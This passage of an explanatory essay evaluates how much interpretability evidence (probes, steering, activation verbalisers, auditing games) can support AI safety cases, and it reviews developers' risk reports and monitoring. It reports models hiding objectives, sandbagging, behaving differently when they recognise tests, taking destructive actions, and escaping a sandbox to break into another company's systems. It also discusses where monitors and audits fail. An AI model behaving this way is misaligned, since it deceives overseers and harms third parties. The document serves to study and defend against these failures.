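Researchers often can't fill in the last column with confidence. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility, and the president asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice before giving the false assurance. MASK would count this as dishonest. When the researchers asked who had probably written prompts like these, Gemini often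 answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. This is fairly good evidence that it treated the prompt as fiction, although asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself make the model more likely to call it unrealistic.

Probes that detect harmful requests can similarly be easily mistaken for probes that detect harmful intentions. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda responded to a claim that probes had detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. He explained that the probes detected whether the *user's request* was harmful, and that the model didn't necessarily intend any harm. The probes worked even on prompts that had tricked the model into helping, because the model still represented the request as harmful.

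Knowing that the agent is role-playing also doesn't show that it is safe. If it mistakes a real server for part of a story, it could delete real logs without intending to deceive anyone. The developer who only wants to rule out deletion should not replace the claim that the agent won't delete logs with a claim about its intent.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If this changes the output, the direction can influence the model, which a probe doesn't show. But the effect may not match the direction's label.

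In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) calculated an "honesty" direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. They added it to models with planted behaviours, hoping the models would reveal them. Adding the direction changed the models' confessions but apparently didn't make them true, as the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. An AI investigator using this tool identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model.

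A successful steering experiment, like a successful swap of activations, shows only that a direction *can* cause a behaviour, not that it normally does.

### Turning activations into text

Probes require researchers to choose a property in advance. *Activation verbalisers* are language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary text, so they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. One type, an *activation oracle*, answers questions about the activations it is given, such as whether the model that produced them has detected that it is being tested.

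In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced another type, which needs no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

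‖h − ĥ‖²

small. Since the description is the only thing that passes between them, it has to contain information about the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training was unstable from that starting point, so the developers first trained both on summaries of the text that preceded each activation, written by Claude.

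An activation contains a lot of information about the prompt, so a verbaliser could reconstruct the prompt and describe what a model would plausibly think on reading it. Researchers call this shortcut *text inversion*. For example, if a prompt asks an agent about a missing log, a verbaliser could guess from the prompt alone that the agent is thinking about logs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared two earlier verbalisers with a model that had no access to the activations, and neither verbaliser did better than the model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate and that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers.

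Researchers can rule out text inversion by keeping the text the same and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three copies received identical text, the verbaliser gave three different answers, so it must have been using something besides the text. This is good evidence that verbalisers can read a model's state, but it doesn't show that every statement in a description is based on that state.

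The training reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a meeting on Tuesday" whenever an activation represents suspicion. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase stands for suspicion, and the pair will get a good score even if nobody has mentioned a meeting. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that researchers could use a description to pick the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The paper conjectures that the same descriptions can't distinguish a true account from a fluent one with a single false claim. An audit may depend on this distinction, because "the agent knows it deleted the log" and "the agent thinks it kept the log" differ in only one claim.

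More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), training doesn't reduce the rate at which they make false claims about the model's input. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. They limited these details by rewarding descriptions for distinguishing whole distributions of possible activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or catch an invented claim. Scores on all their tests improved early in training, but further training sometimes lowered them. Scores improved when they added extensions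 that reduce the number of false claims and let the verbaliser use activations from several layers and positions.

A verbaliser can also leave out information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from what an oracle can put into words, and reports blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. Researchers can treat a mention of deception as a hypothesis to test, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that the model is honest.

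### Words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more direct method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* produces a list of words without a second language model to write them. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model says now or later, averaged over many contexts. For layer ℓ, they calculate

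J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of positions. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them in the current conversation.

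Gurnee and colleagues call the corresponding part of the activations the *J-space*. They argue that it resembles the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, where a small amount of information is available for report and for many kinds of reasoning. When the J-space was suppressed, models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

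The lens produced useful clues in safety tests. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. It also sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model was being tested. Removing those representations could make a previously well-behaved model behave maliciously, which suggests that recognising the test had affected its behaviour.

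Gurnee and colleagues also saw "fictional" when Claude played another character, so the word alone doesn't show whether the model is telling a story or hiding something from a tester. The intervention is more informative because it shows what the representation does.

The lens reportedly captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. The basic version covers only concepts that fit into one token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Most of the model's features also lie outside the J-space. If complex reasoning has to pass through this space, the lens might help detect strategic deception. But a trained reflex to delete logs could bypass the space, as fluent writing does.

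### Auditing games

Auditing games test whether any of these methods help people find a problem they don't already know about. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams investigate the model without being told what the behaviour is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. Nanda says that a team using sparse autoencoders won quickly, and he regards this as a good example of what interpretability should do for safety. But part of the task was searching training documents, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the teams could read activations.

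AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that researchers can repeat the game. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator played 16 times per model with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

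| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the investigator's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator perform slightly worse.

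Investigators sometimes had relevant information but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. For another model, which was biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the investigator's success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, and activation oracles raised it to 14 in 16.

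A clean audit with success rates like these shouldn't reassure a developer very much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, it would be about 8%. These figures also assume that natural goals are as easy to find as planted ones, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may make planted behaviours easier to find.

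The assumption of no false alarms is generous too. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models alongside models that sandbagged, meaning that they hid a capability during a test. In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, partly because the opposing team had given them odd habits such as overusing double negatives. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the odd habits also triggered the probes.

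In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better as a remedy than as a detector. A developer could use it without knowing whether or why a model was hiding its ability. But these models had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to fix.

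## How much explanation a deployment decision needs

The developer has to decide whether to release the agent before every question about its internals has an answer. It usually has several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive, so how much an explanation has to establish depends on what the other evidence already covers.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case combines the evidence into one argument. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that they could also help AI developers regulate themselves and help governments regulate developers. A safety case starts with a top claim about a system in a particular setting. It divides that claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claims.

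Suppose the top claim is that, on customers' servers, the agent deletes an audit log in at most one run in a million. The case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to delete a log on ordinary tasks | 10,000 clean test runs | Customers' tasks resemble the test tasks |
| It has no hidden objective that would lead it to delete logs | An audit | The audit would probably find such an objective |
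| It didn't behave well in the tests merely because it recognised them | An experiment that suppresses the recognition | The experiment changes nothing else that matters |
| If it does try, the server usually stops it | Attacks by skilled testers | The agent can't do anything the testers didn't try |

The 10,000 clean runs show only, at 95% confidence, that the agent tries to delete a log in fewer than 3 in 10,000 runs. The server would therefore have to stop all but one in 300 attempts. If the agent recognised the tests, that limit on attempts is unreliable.

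*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four categories. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer can't make a similar argument about deleting a log if the agent has permission to delete files. Another is that control measures are strong enough, and the server's defences would support this kind of argument.

An explanation of the agent's internals could be the main argument, with a proof or estimate from the weights replacing most of the table. It would then have to meet the full standard of the top claim. An explanation could also support the tests. If an intervention shows that the agent recognises logs by their contents and not their names, the developer has a better reason to expect good behaviour with unusual file names. The developer could also use an explanation to check whether the agent recognised the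 tests as tests. A fairly crude explanation might be enough for this, because the developer would use it only to decide whether to trust other evidence. But if the explanation is wrong, the developer may rely on tests that the agent recognised.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance, criticise existing safety cases for alignment in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), using deceptive alignment as a case study. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. A safety case for such a model depends mostly on the sub-claims about hidden objectives and whether the model recognises tests, which are the hardest to support by watching what it does.

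### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden objective, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of models that don't have one. If the audit catches a share s of the models that do, then after a clean result

P(hidden objective | clean) = 0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × 0.95)

When s is 0.8, this is 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%.

| Share of hidden objectives caught | Chance of one after a clean result | Chance of one after an alarm |
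|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 99.1% | 0.1% | 69% |

An alarm from the weakest of these audits multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 16, while a clean result divides them by less than 5. The developer can also investigate an alarm. If researchers find a prompt that makes the agent delete a log, the audit's error rates no longer matter, because they have seen the deletion happen. A clean result gives them nothing similar to investigate, and it could mean either that there is no hidden objective or that the audit missed one.

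Eliminating false alarms would make a clean result only slightly more reassuring, lowering the 2.3% to 2.2%. The share of hidden objectives that the audit misses matters much more, and the best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts.

Demonstrating a detection rate of 99.1% would also be difficult. By the 3/n rule, auditors would have to catch about 330 planted objectives in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than 0.9%. AuditBench has 56 models, built from only 14 behaviours.

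There are other ways to reach a low figure. If the developer had good reason to start at 1% instead of 10%, an audit that catches 80% of hidden objectives would leave about 0.2%. Starting from 10%, the audit would have to catch 98% to do as well. A hidden objective also doesn't always lead to harm:

P(harm from a hidden objective) = P(hidden objective) × P(harm | hidden objective)

If a 2.3% risk remains after a clean audit and the server's defences would stop the agent 96% of the time, the chance of harm is about 0.09%. An audit that is too weak to be the main argument could therefore be good enough as part of a larger case, if the estimate for the defences is sound.

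### From planted objectives to natural ones

These detection rates come from models in which researchers planted something to find. Researchers have no large collection of models that developed hidden objectives without anyone intending it, so they have to infer how well an audit would work on such models.

A figure like 0.1% requires a very strong inference from planted objectives to natural ones. Suppose an audit catches every planted objective and every natural objective that resembles them, but no others. If 80% of natural objectives resemble planted ones, a clean result still leaves a 2.3% risk. Reducing that to 0.1% would require about 99.1% of natural objectives to resemble planted ones, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that.

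Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues warned about AuditBench. But they could also be harder, because someone who plants an objective can tie it to one specific input, while there is no particular reason to expect that from ordinary training.

A developer could at least test how well an audit transfers between planting methods. For example, one team could keep some methods secret until the auditors have finished designing the audit. If the auditors catch 95% of objectives planted by familiar methods but only 60% of those planted by new ones, the developer shouldn't use the 95% figure in the calculation. A small drop would be reassuring, although natural objectives might differ from planted ones in ways that planting methods don't differ from each other.

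### Anthropic's 2024 sketches

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three arguments that a developer might make about a model capable of sabotage. Examples of sabotage included inserting subtle security flaws into code, hiding abilities during tests and manipulating the monitoring of other models. All the evidence in the sketches was hypothetical, and Anthropic did not commit to using any of the arguments.

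The first sketch used interpretability as the main argument. The hypothetical developer would train sparse autoencoders on every layer and pick out features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. It would monitor the most worrying features in deployment and end any session in which one activated. If this happened more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model. The monitoring supported the claim that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without being detected.

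A separate experiment was meant to support the claim that the model did not change its behaviour when it recognised a test. The developer would run each test twice, telling the model once that it was in a real, unmonitored conversation and once that it was in a test. Both times, the developer would steer features related to truth so that the model treated the statement as true. The model's good results would be easier to trust if, when it believed it was unmonitored, it took no opportunity to misbehave and showed no more ability than when it believed it was in a test.

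The argument required only that harmful reasoning reliably activate some of the features, even if the features weren't a correct account of how the model computes. To check this, the developer would build three models with plausible kinds of misalignment. The features would have to activate in every instance of bad behaviour, and switching them off would have to prevent it. Finally, one team would try to build a misaligned model that another team couldn't catch using the same procedure.

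The sketch also included a way to deal with missing features. The developer would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a trigger, and how many times a feature must occur before an autoencoder learns it. If planting a trigger takes 1,000 examples and learning a feature takes 100 occurrences, an autoencoder trained on a little over a tenth of the training data should get enough examples to learn the trigger's feature. This relies on the assumption that natural misalignment needs at least as many examples as a deliberately designed trigger. The assumption is plausible, but Anthropic recognised that the measurements might not be favourable enough to make the method practical.

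Anthropic thought none of the three sketches fully succeeded. A feature for harmful plans might also activate when a model writes about a fictional villain, and features might stop working after a long conversation if the model's representations change. Strong steering could make the model behave oddly or detect that something was wrong. It was also unclear what should count as winning the game between the two teams. A team that loses once, changes its procedure and then wins every round may only have learned to catch that particular opponent.

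The second sketch was based on the assumption that the model might be malign. It relied on *AI control*, meaning restrictions and monitoring that limit what such a model can do, which was meant to reduce the chance of harm given a hidden objective in the formula above. The third sketch was about whether a particular stage of training could have made the model malign.

### What Anthropic's checks have supported

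Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is structured much like a safety case. Its first claim is about what to expect before examining the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. The second is that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and the third is that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. These claims correspond roughly to the starting probability, the audit and the check for test recognition. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* also breaks its argument about sabotage into numbered claims.

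Anthropic's recent checks of model internals matter mainly for deciding how far to trust the assessment. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports evidence from the model's internals that, in about 29% of audit transcripts, it privately considered whether it was being tested. It also occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing that reasoning down. These findings suggest that a monitor reading only the model's written reasoning would miss some reasoning that matters.

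When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. This supports the claim that the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model in April 2026. The check weakened the case for release, which is a good sign that Anthropic was not using it only for reassurance.

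Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware the actions were transgressive while taking them. That conclusion counts against the explanation that the model didn't realise it was breaking a rule, but it doesn't show that the model had a harmful objective of its own, since the model was apparently still trying to complete the user's task.

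None of these findings establishes that a model has no hidden objective. The argument for release rested at least partly on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not extend capabilities beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

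When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so in this case observed model behavior changed the conclusion.

### What OpenAI has proposed and done

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

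The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. Anthropic's first sketch kept its features out of training for a similar reason. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed them would still need a separate argument for release.

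OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring during training, when it is less certain about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls in deployment.

OpenAI's clearest use of model internals is in monitoring. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first of several monitoring layers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a reviewer model then examines the model's reasoning and tool use, and that an investigative agent can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to intervene. A probe in this role supports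 only the claim that some activity deserves a closer look. A fair number of false alarms is therefore acceptable, but if the later layers look only at what the probes flag, they will never examine anything the probes miss.

OpenAI replayed records of a July incident through its new monitoring. In that incident, its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This replay is weaker evidence than a separate incident in September, because OpenAI built the monitoring after learning what had happened in July. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed.

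OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, none of which uses probes: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so a developer who detects this recognition still has to find out which way it changed the result.

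### Interpretability as one layer of evidence

Nanda doubts that interpretability can rule out deception, because the part of a model that remains unexplained could contain it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the hope of understanding so much of a model that the remainder would be too small to contain any deception. He doesn't think researchers will understand that much, because models are too messy. He compares the guarantee people want to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

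He still thinks interpretability can help investigate incidents and detect when models recognize that they are being tested. Probes are also cheap enough to use every time a model runs, whereas a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would be very expensive for Google. He was more cautious about how well probes would withstand attacks, since few people had yet had the chance to try. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be extremely important, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important.

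Several mediocre methods can together be as good as one excellent one if each fails for different reasons. Suppose three audits each catch 80% of hidden objectives and wrongly flag 5% of sound models. If their errors are independent, clean results from all three reduce the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.1%. But if one hidden objective in ten is invisible to all three, clean results would reduce it only to about 1.3%, even if each audit still catches 80% overall. A fourth audit with the same blind spot wouldn't lower it further.

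This kind of correlated failure is one of three concerns in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. Many of the evaluators in the system card's assessment came from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The other two are that Anthropic underestimated test recognition and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write. The critique concludes only that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

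Anthropic has tested for one form of this problem. *Section 4b*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an experiment on whether Claude models rate transcripts more highly when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about favouritism, but two models without that bias could still overlook the same flaw in a transcript.

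Evidence from a model's internals is most valuable when it supplements other evidence that fails for different reasons. A probe might detect reasoning that a model never writes down, and a person reading the transcript might notice a problem that the probe's training examples didn't include. This advantage shrinks if the same family of models labels the features, writes the probes' training examples and judges the transcripts. In Anthropic's first sketch, a weaker, more trustworthy model labeled the features, but Anthropic noted that labeling the subtlest ones might require a model strong enough to be a threat itself.

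Developers can partly measure how much two methods' misses overlap by testing both on planted objectives. If each method misses 20 of 100 and their errors are independent, about four objectives should be missed by both. If 15 are missed by both, the second method catches only five of the 20 that the first missed, and the developer shouldn't multiply the two error rates. Like the detection rate, the overlap could differ for natural objectives.

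A layer can also do harm if people trust it too much. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety, and they treat interpretability as one method among many. A developer who relaxes the server's defences because a probe has flagged nothing could easily end up with a more dangerous system than a developer who never used the probe.

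### Regulators and standards

Apparently, no regulator or standards body has publicly accepted an explanation of a model's internals as sufficient evidence that the model is safe. Developers mostly set their own standards of evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies and discussed guidance from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53.

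OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company manages risks under the EU and California laws. It also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Complying with that standard wouldn't show that a particular agent leaves audit logs alone. A regulator that wanted to accept an internals-based audit would have to decide what detection rate to require, which planted models to measure it on, and who chooses them.
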